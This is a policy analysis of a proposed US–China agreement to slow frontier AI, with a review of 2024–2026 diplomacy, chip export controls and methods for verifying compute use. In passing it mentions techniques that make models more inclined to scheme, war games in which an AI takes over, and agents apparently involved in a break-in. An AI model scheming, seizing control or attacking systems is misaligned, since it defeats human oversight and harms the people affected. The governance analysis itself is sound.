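Alexander reports that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on compute being the main driver of progress. In the scenario, AI research uses about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, 200 times as many as the project under the power station has.

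Kokotajlo adds an argument for people who think a small project could move much faster. If 100,000 chips in a basement could produce superintelligence in two years, he says, the leading companies could do it in a few months with what they have. Anyone who fears such a small project should therefore fear the present race even more.

That is a good argument for preferring the deal to a race, but it doesn't make the hidden project safe. Under the deal, the open projects would deliberately go slowly, so their 200-fold advantage in chips would count for less. Kokotajlo answers that governments could adjust the pace of the open projects to keep them ahead. He also admits that the hidden project would probably take many of its ideas from them, so speeding them up would help it too. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on how much useful research reaches the hidden project, and Plan A would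 publish that research.

### Publishing the leader's research

Companies would have to post the activity of their training data centres online as it happened, including the design of their models and how they trained and tried to align them. They would keep the model weights secret. Ordinary use of AI would take place in separate data centres, where Kokotajlo says customers would keep their privacy.

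He wants public logs because he doesn't trust auditors alone to catch violations. A company or government might corrupt them. They might also think a project is harmless safety research when it makes a model much more capable. And if they visited only once a month, a company could do as it liked in between. If the logs were public, rival companies, academics and foreign governments could look for violations too. Some of his co-authors thought normal auditing would probably be enough.

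Inspectors would still have to confirm that the logs came from the chips in the building and that nobody had tampered with the monitors. The logs of declared data centres also can't reveal undeclared ones. Alexander describes the deal as "trustless", meaning each side would be safe even if the other cheated as much as it could. But both governments would have to trust the original count of chips, and an error in that count would affect every later stage.

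Publication would also give American methods to Chinese companies. Unlike most disclosures in earlier proposals, this one would hurt the leading state more than the trailing one, and it could not be undone. Kokotajlo concedes that it is in some ways a gift to China, but he thinks the gift is small because he assumes that Chinese intelligence has already deeply penetrated the American companies. If he is wrong, the United States would be giving away much more than he supposes. It would keep its lead in chips either way.

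Letting others catch up is one of the aims of AI 2040: Plan A, because its authors fear a world in which one company or government controls all the best AI. They also hoped that publishing research would slow it down, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can read immediately. Critics replied that being first is still valuable and that researchers like working where they can publish. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

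One commenter there thought the whole approach dangerous because, if someone published a far more efficient way to train AI, superintelligence might run on modest hardware and controls on large data centres would be useless. The commenter wanted the two governments to ban the spread of such research and to station their own researchers in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the efficient method, and each could run it in secret. The project replied that it was open to stricter limits on research, but that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

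Customers' privacy is less secure than Kokotajlo's description suggests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, or 0.05% of the total of 200 million, could run under a full guarantee that nobody stores users' queries. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. That concession would be easy to make, and voters in a democracy would probably insist on it.

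### Who decides when the ceiling rises

After the pause, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train new models under a limit on capability. Alexander describes a moving ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop at AI roughly as good as the top human experts. They would keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and set huge numbers of them to work on alignment. Superintelligence would follow around 2040 if that work succeeded, and otherwise the pause could continue.

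Alexander gives several reasons for not slowing AI development further. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, a hidden project gains on the others every year, and better hardware may eventually let a university train a dangerous AI. He concludes that the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. MIRI's halt might have to last longer.

Alexander's version, a shared ceiling, suggests that neither country can go higher until both agree, so new work would wait if they disagreed. Kokotajlo describes a looser arrangement in which each government would regulate its own companies, watch what the other allowed, and complain if it was alarmed. New work would go ahead despite a disagreement until someone stopped it.

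*Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes at length the scenario's example of such a quarrel. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. These models would be worth a great deal of money, but regulators check a model's safety before release, and those checks would be useless if the model could gain new abilities afterwards. China's regulators accept the work, but America's want it banned. The US president and Xi Jinping threaten each other until Xi agrees to ban the work if the United States does the same. More generally, a practice ends when a majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

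The critic finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain how the two states would settle disputes, which a state will want to know before giving a rival the means to cripple its economy. Treaties normally narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's procedures were meant to do. The critic doubts that the omission is an oversight, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

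One of the authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to add and would gladly accept a better procedure. He argued that even without one, governments would be better off than they are now if they could see each other's research and bargain over it. The critic answered that the missing procedure is itself an obstacle to signing, because a senior official would see the new vulnerability as definite but the danger from AI as diffuse and uncertain.

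The obvious fix is to ban a new method until both regulators approve it. That would give each country a veto, as in MIRI's Executive Council, and Kokotajlo doesn't want development to depend on one government's approval. But if either country can proceed over the other's objection, the ceiling hardly limits development.

Regulators might also be too slow. In a scenario one commenter imagined, an American agency of 200 people tries to deal with an Indian company that has published too little about a new technique. By the time the agency has opened talks, European and American companies have copied the technique. Two months later, there are signs that it makes models more inclined to scheme, and the president is busy with other disputes. In reality, even METR's narrow report on the Hugging Face break-in took weeks. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more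 than half.

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve a dangerous model by mistake, particularly in the early years, when they have the least experience. According to 80,000 Hours, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. He defends the plan only as the least bad one he knows.

### Why China might accept a tie, and why America might

Under Plan A, the leading state would give up its fastest research and publish the rest. In return, it would mostly get protection from risks created by its own AI progress. Kokotajlo argues that the deal would make American companies less likely to lose control of their models, make it harder for a president or chief executive to use AI to seize power at home, and reduce the risk of war with countries that feared being left behind. He thinks Washington is probably the harder of the two governments to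 persuade, because a government in the lead tends to believe that things are going well.

China would get what Astral Codex Ten calls an "enforced tie", which a state that expects to lose the race should prefer. The tie would cover only how capable the models are. The United States would keep more chips, so it could run more copies of equally capable models. The tie partly answers Salib and Goldstein's objection that China won't accept permanent second place, though Chinese officials might still object to the American advantage in chips.

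Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't yet take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, and believe that time is on their side. As long as both are true, he thinks they will probably refuse a joint slowdown. He expects them to realise at some point that the American advantage in compute will keep them behind, and that it could be dangerous for them if the United States had superintelligence even six months before they did.

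The critic is less sure. The American lead of about eight months might shrink, and Chinese leaders might not find it frightening even if it grew. China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and the critic thinks it would be strange for a confident rising power to decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history. One author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but said the United States would then have more.

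This reply makes it likely that one of the two governments will want a deal at any given time, but both must want one at the same time. If their only motive is fear of losing, that will happen only when neither can tell who is ahead. Fear of the technology itself is a better basis for a deal because it doesn't depend on which side is ahead.

Two governments that both fear AI would still be tempted to cheat. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion observed that they might agree on the safest level of AI, yet each could gain power by going slightly above it. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, since each could gain by exceeding the lower one too. Countries do sometimes honour commitments against their own interests, as someone replied, but Plan A offers better protection because people could spot a violation at a declared site almost at once.

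### Starting in Washington

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had opened with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match the limits. He credits critics for this change of mind, and he sympathizes with a complaint by Richard Ngo, who thought domestic politics might drive AI policy more than international rivalry does. Many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do, so treating a deal with China as a precondition for them concedes too much.

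The joint deal might also well come too late by Kokotajlo's own estimate. It begins in 2029 in the scenario, and in July 2026 he put even odds on AI taking over AI research by the end of 2028. A domestic rule needn't wait for a summit or for two years of work on monitoring equipment.

He tentatively proposes making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, so they would have to cut that share by 60%. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. The rule might also make AI cheaper for customers, and the government could enforce it without much expertise, since it would only need to know roughly what kind of work each data centre was doing.

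Suppose the American lead is eight months and China keeps going at full speed. If American progress ran at half its normal pace for a year, the lead would shrink to two months. If progress slowed by only a quarter, the lead would shrink to five months. Kokotajlo expects China to gain much less than this, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones that slowing the leader also slows the follower. How much it slows the follower is the question tilmanr and Schaeffer raised, and nobody has measured it well.

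The change brings Plan A close to Osgood's method. It would also partly meet the demand in Chinese state media for proof that Washington's rules bind American companies, provided that Beijing, and not only American officials, could check compliance with the 80% rule.

The original joint start protects the leader better, because neither country limits itself until it can inspect the other. With the domestic start, China benefits from an American slowdown before promising anything. Kokotajlo would open talks at the same time and ask for a plan to match the limits within four weeks, which is very optimistic. But losing a few months of lead is tolerable for a modest limit, and the United States could lift it if China raced ahead. For the full pause, waiting for China would make more sense.

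### Limiting chips instead of ideas

Plan A restrains new methods while letting companies keep building data centres. Tom Davidson objected that this piles up "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, companies would have far more compute for a race than they had when the deal began. Kokotajlo accepts the danger. A path to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take only a month by 2033.

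Davidson would reverse the limits, restricting new data centres and letting software improve. If that deal failed, companies would first have to build the chips they lacked. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but raises several objections. Unlike chips, which a government can destroy, a training method cannot be uninvented. New methods are also more likely than extra copies of a familiar model to break existing safety techniques. Plentiful compute would also let developers choose a safer design even if it was ten times less efficient.

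Hidden projects support the same conclusion, since they can copy a published method but not a data centre. The best argument for Davidson's side is that limits on compute are easier to enforce, because officials can count chips and factories. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this would also require less intrusive inspections. One participant in the discussion thought that strictly limiting the supply of compute, while still allowing slower progress in methods, could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

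Another wanted to go further and destroy the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement wouldn't immediately restart the race. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it was unsure because countries could hide chips. A secret stock of 100,000 would give a country little advantage while everyone else had millions, but it might be decisive after everyone else had given theirs up.

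The proponent answered that chips probably fail after about five years and that the hidden project would have nowhere to buy replacements. If a secret project did build a superior AI under Plan A, it would also have a world full of data centres and robots to take over. These are serious points against Plan A. Kokotajlo still prefers it, mainly because he doubts that a complete shutdown would survive changes of government, but he says he might switch if convinced that such deals could last for decades.

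### Staying in as power shifts

Plan A would have to survive more than ten years of very rapid change. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and Beijing would take little comfort from having equally capable models. In the scenario, the governments respond by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that they all monitor, and by limiting the supply of chips and robots so that economies only double each year. By then, an agreement about training has become one about how fast whole countries may grow, which gives the governments far more to inspect and argue over.

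Kokotajlo thinks the reasons to stay in the agreement would get stronger with time, since economies would depend more on AI and a breakdown would hurt them more. This may hold for two countries that depend equally on AI. If one could manage better without AI, it would have less to fear from a breakdown, and the other country would know that.

He also described how the deal might end without open cheating. A new president favours faster AI, some alignment research has gone well, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this but aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies over it, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be better than today's race, because researchers would have had several more years to learn.

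The group has run about 100 war games on such situations. About ten began with Washington and Beijing already interested in something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. The organisers assumed this interest, so the games don't test whether the two governments would ever develop it. Some of these games still ended badly. In one, the countries restricted compute without publishing research, and few people could work with the most advanced models, so alignment made little progress. After a couple of years a new administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and the AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls that something like this happened about twice.

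## Chip sales and AI talks between Washington and Beijing, 2024–2026

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Washington, they had also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military operations. Neither had accepted a limit on the models it could build or opened a data centre to the other. The United States had begun licensing sales of advanced chips to China, mainly in return for money.

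### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), a planned second round did not go ahead after Donald Trump returned to office.

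Biden and Xi did agree on one statement, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up little, because its own nuclear policy had required the same since 2022. The statement concerns how a state uses AI and leaves both countries free to build whatever models they like, so it isn't a capability restraint. It isn't a transparency concession either, since neither government offered to let the other check its command systems.

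### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments published very different accounts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and a new Board of Trade, but not AI. Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that Washington was advertising deals after the visit, while Beijing was advertising a doctrine.

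Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the AI talks on television. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. As Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out, this moved attention away from what the two states themselves might do. That also makes it an easy subject to agree on, since neither state has to give up anything of its own.

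The talks had become more urgent because of Mythos, a new American model that was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Anthropic had given only selected users access to it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that US companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

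### Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators took charge of the new talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first session during trade consultations in New York, according to a CCTV News report carried by the financial site Wallstreetcn. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials meet often and can offer concessions on tariffs or chips, which the diplomats in Geneva could not easily do. But they may also treat AI safety as another item to exchange for concessions on goods such as soybeans.

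Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. A comparison of the year's three summits shows that the official texts largely matched this time.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Fact sheet does not mention AI | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
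| Washington, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits, meeting next by November; incident channel | Dialogue on risks and benefits, meeting next in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans must be involved in major military operations | Xi calls for better communication on AI risks and for human control; no military agreement mentioned |

The September texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence, both in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and in its Chinese text. This difference is harmless, but it suggests that the two governments can understand even a one-page agreement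 differently.

The incident channel comes closest to a transparency concession, because a state that used it would be telling its rival about a failure. However, nobody has publicly defined an incident, so each state can stay silent without breaking any rule. The two governments also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

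Such a channel might add little by itself, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. OpenAI disclosed its role within two days of tracing the attack to its own agents, so Washington could have given Beijing very little notice. To warn Beijing earlier, Washington would have needed OpenAI to report the signs its staff had seen in late May. A channel between governments is therefore useful only if companies have to report to their own government first.

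Trump, for his part, said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What came of the November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest transparency concession, since a government's tests reveal which dangers it can recognise. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) linked the exchange to the coming summit in Shenzhen.

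Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

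But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no such agreement. In that account, Xi says the two countries should communicate more about the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but a general wish for human control is much weaker than a rule about military operations. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even if both governments confirm it, the agreement would limit how they use AI but not what AI they develop.

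Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue or an exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the promised November round took place. The summit also did not bring the two governments closer on global rules. At the wider leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed international regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

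The next opportunity is a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will also have their trade truce to discuss, since it expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Chips for safety

Looser export controls are the most obvious concession Washington could offer. In a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would let China buy more or better chips, and China would accept duties such as testing models before release or reporting its data centres. Washington could allow the sales in instalments, as Schelling advised, and withhold the next one if China failed to meet a commitment.

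The United States has already offered China some chips without asking for any of this. One is Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Scholars at Fudan University write that, under American regulations from January 2026, the US government takes part of the revenue from each sale and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. They also cite a Reuters report that Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each.

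One company's allowance nearly equals the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Ten allowances would total about 750,000 H100-equivalents, roughly nine times Horinger's estimated capacity. The terms the Fudan scholars describe don't require China to declare a data centre, test a model or limit a training run. Washington could instead have divided the same chips into ten shipments of 75,000 and released each one after China took a verified step.

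China barely took up the offer. Nvidia had delivered no H200s by late May, and in November Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders". He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought was probably many years behind. The Fudan scholars blame the terms as well. They say the revenue share would mean accepting American authority over China's supply chain, and the testing raises fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

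Lee describes a dispute inside China. The leading AI companies want the chips, especially for work that Chinese chips cannot yet do well, but security officials don't want China to rely on American chips for long. Aidan Powers-Riggs, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, adds that Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, which makes relying on them even harder for Beijing to accept.

China has bought so few H200s that Washington has given up little of what it could trade for safety concessions. But as long as the licences stand, China can buy H200s without making any such concession, so Washington can no longer offer them as a reward. It would first have to withdraw the licences, which Beijing would see as a new restriction, or offer something better. In November the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, so Washington can still offer faster chips, although these would do more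 to narrow the American lead.

Low Chinese demand for the H200 is a more basic problem for trading chips for safety. If Beijing would rather endure a shortage than depend on American hardware, even a generous offer may win very few concessions. But the shortage was real, since Chinese companies had been renting a great deal of computing power abroad.

### The rule of 16 November

Washington restricted this rented capacity just as Trump set off for China. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced limits on chip exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must also apply for licences to import advanced chips. The rule would probably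 hurt Chinese companies that train models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

In some ways, the United States would do better to offer China rented computing than chips. It can't get a chip back once it has reached China, but a foreign data centre can stop serving a Chinese customer within a day. Washington could therefore restore access for a few months at a time, as long as China kept its side of a bargain. But Beijing would have to accept the sort of dependence it fears.

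Officials would have the power to run such an exchange. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department is involved in both the AI talks and the chip controls. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so Commerce could presumably loosen or tighten controls in small steps. But the government published the rule three days before a summit without publicly offering to relax it in return for anything.

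A country that can get chips illegally also has less reason to disclose information in exchange for legal sales. Since 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought many Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into diversion to China (ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, but the company reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to PBS News. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek.

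Huang's testimony makes it harder for anyone in Washington to dismiss the missing chips as a rumour, though it doesn't establish how many there are. Better enforcement would make legal chips more valuable to China and give Chinese officials another reason to see the whole system as an attempt to hold their country back.

### Certified rules as the price of chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposes an international agency to certify countries' safety regulation of frontier AI. Under a companion treaty, no country could import advanced chips without a certificate. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection and can get help with civilian nuclear technology.

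A certificate from an international body would probably be easier for Beijing to accept than an American licence. China might also qualify quite quickly, at least formally. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. However, the early rules were mostly meant to control online information, so certifiers would have to check whether the tests also covered dangers such as help with making pathogens.

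The threat of losing imports matters only to a country that wants them, and China's reluctance to import the H200 suggests that it might do without the certificate and keep building its own chips. The rule would put more pressure on countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which have no comparable chip industry. Other states would also learn much less from a certificate than from an inspection, since a government can have excellent regulations and still run a secret project.

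### Safety measures in parallel

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would keep chips out of the talks. He thinks a binding agreement is probably impossible for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would regulate its own companies because it believed this served its own security, whatever the other did. Officials would also warn each other of new threats and share methods for testing whether a model can, for example, design a pathogen or evade human control.

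Sharing tests carries some risk, since a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. Sheehan would judge each exchange by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to use it. Where the technical details were too sensitive to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

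Sheehan thinks officials can usually tell in conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he doesn't expect them to trust each other's promises. That knowledge is useful even if it doesn't prove that anyone will act. Without such contact, each government would assume that the other was racing ahead with no precautions.

He rejects trading chips for safety work because work done as a "half-hearted concession" would fail, and says the United States should walk away if this is all that China wants. His argument is strong for research or testing, which a reluctant laboratory can do without real effort. It is weaker for a chip declaration, because inspectors can count chips whether or not the state that owns them cares about safety. Chips might therefore be a reasonable trade for disclosure even if they are a bad one for better safety research.

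Parallel measures are practical because neither country has to wait for the other and the leader doesn't have to hand over hardware. But a government that would pause only if its rival paused too needs some assurance about the rival. Staged bargains are meant to provide that assurance, which even good talks about testing won't supply. Sheehan concedes that his approach might be insufficient.

A Brookings Institution analysis, as Fudan University's scholars summarise it, goes slightly further. It recommends that the two countries set up working channels for reporting incidents, classifying risks and handling crises, along with some limited transparency, even if they refuse hard limits on development. Officials could do all of this without negotiating over chips or training.

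Another think tank, the Institute for Progress, wants to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. This would give the talks a practical purpose without committing either government to a limit. MIRI's plan also starts such work in its first stage. The work could begin with a small project, such as having American and Chinese engineers try to tell training from inference on the same set of test chips. If they failed, the governments would find out before relying on a treaty.

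Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, suggests that Washington consider letting China use advanced American models to help defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. If Lee is right about Chinese fears of Mythos, Beijing might value such access more than H200s. But a model that can find weaknesses in China's own networks can also find them in other networks, so Washington would have to control its use closely.

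### Doubts in Washington

Some American experts see little point in trading at all. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks talks on AI safety help relations but wants export controls tightened at the same time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank hawkish on China, judges that technology talks with Beijing have produced little of substance despite plenty of process. The Geneva talks, which ended after one round, support that criticism.

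The National Institute for Public Policy distrusts arms control deals in general because it thinks Washington keeps observing them after its rivals have stopped. The history of chip controls gives some reason to doubt that Washington would do this with an AI agreement. It tightened its controls just before a friendly summit, so it doesn't seem afraid to upset Beijing over chips. But no agreement was at stake then, and a president who had signed one might be slower to admit that it was failing.

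### What Beijing wants from the talks

Chinese officials say they want the talks to continue, but not as a substitute for wider rules. In September foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026). Trump's opposition to global rules makes agreement on the UN's role unlikely. A bilateral deal would be easier, though Beijing might have to explain to its partners why it had settled for one.

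At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks. He was probably referring to export controls, among other things. Chinese state media and commentators are more openly suspicious. Asia Times reported in July that they attributed the American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and expected any further restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

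The Fudan University scholars write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. But they call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks, and expect phased technical consultations rather than one sweeping deal. On this view, Washington would show good faith by easing its controls before or alongside any Chinese step on safety. Sheehan would refuse that trade, and a Chinese government that saw chips as the test of American sincerity could conclude from his refusal that Washington was not sincere.

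## What can be verified before the next stage begins

At the end of 2026, inspectors could check a declaration of chips with methods from earlier treaties, but nobody had a tested way to check what a large data centre was computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assess which kinds of agreement states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They judge that states could already verify a deal to share chips or knowledge of AI's risks, provided the giver could tolerate some misuse. States could verify rules on what data centres compute only after the five years of effort.

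According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a government can cheat on such rules in four ways. It can misreport what its chips did, honestly report work that breaks the rules, leave some work at a known site out of its report, or keep chips that nobody else knows about. A government that cheats would choose whichever is hardest to detect, so an agreement is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

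### Chip declarations

The best way to test a state's declaration of its chips is to check it against the manufacturer's records. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from those records and ask to see each chip, or proof that it was destroyed. Baker and colleagues would track chips this way from manufacture to disposal, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. If inspectors sampled only from the state's own list, they could check the chips on it but would not find any the state had left out.

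Suppose a factory's records list 2 million chips and the state cannot show inspectors 5% of them. A random sample of 100 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip more than 99% of the time. Inspectors would then know that chips were missing, and very roughly how many, but not where they were or whether they still worked.

The method suits new chips better than old ones, whose records may be incomplete. A smuggled chip appears in Nvidia's records under its first buyer, who may be in a third country, so a count of American chips in China has to start with worldwide sales. For Chinese chips, inspectors would need Huawei's production records, which Beijing might consider more sensitive than the addresses of its data centres.

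Satellite images can locate a large site but give only a rough estimate of its computing capacity. For Horinger, declarations of 50,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents would both fit within Epoch AI's 90% range. A power meter narrows the range, because each type of chip has a known power draw, but a site also uses electricity for cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, along with financial audits and information from suppliers.

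*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

A declaration mostly reveals how many chips a state has and where they are. Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than how the state uses them, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because both countries also had missile submarines at sea, which a list of bases would not locate. For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine and fit with monitors before the owner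 moved them to a secret location.

The main uncertainty is how many chips are undeclared. Even if a search found 98.5% of chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the other 1.5% would be outside every check described below.

### Notice of training runs

A state that receives notice of a training run wants to know that the run matched the notice and that there were no others.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone who later sees the file can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file, but cannot work out the contents from the hash alone. A developer could hand over a hash of its code and training data before a run, and reveal the contents only if challenged. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, suggests requiring developers to do this for every saved version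 of a model. Hashing is a mature technique and takes very little computation.

Without monitoring devices, detecting unannounced training runs depends mainly on people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in the paper describing GPT-4, 529 in Llama 3's and 1,254 in Gemini's. A government hiding a comparable project would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, giving them regular meetings with inspectors, and offering rewards for reporting violations. Inspectors would ask only questions from an agreed list, to limit what else they learned.

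States could quickly set up a programme for reporting violations. Nobody knows how well it would work, because that depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal they are. If nobody reports a violation, either there was none or the people who knew about it said nothing.

### Whether chips are used only for inference

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, so a sensor on a chip's power supply can help tell them apart. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200, the chip that Washington has licensed for sale to China. Software learned the pattern of permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

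The detector that Kimpson tested flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training. On the test day it also caught all 188 short episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In two earlier experiments that Kimpson reviews, software trained on labelled examples of both kinds of work reached 97% and 98% accuracy but did much worse against some disguises it had not seen.

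These are good results for a single chip running a very small model, but false alarms would be a problem at scale. If each of 81,000 chips, Horinger's estimated capacity, had a sensor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 9,200 an hour. That rate is based on only one alarm, which is too few to establish it. Large training runs use many chips at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, but this would need testing on a real cluster.

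The recording of permitted work is the method's weak point. In one test the recording was incomplete, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. Inspectors could expose that fault by running some training themselves and checking whether the monitor detected it. But a recording the operator has deliberately corrupted can still pass this check, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

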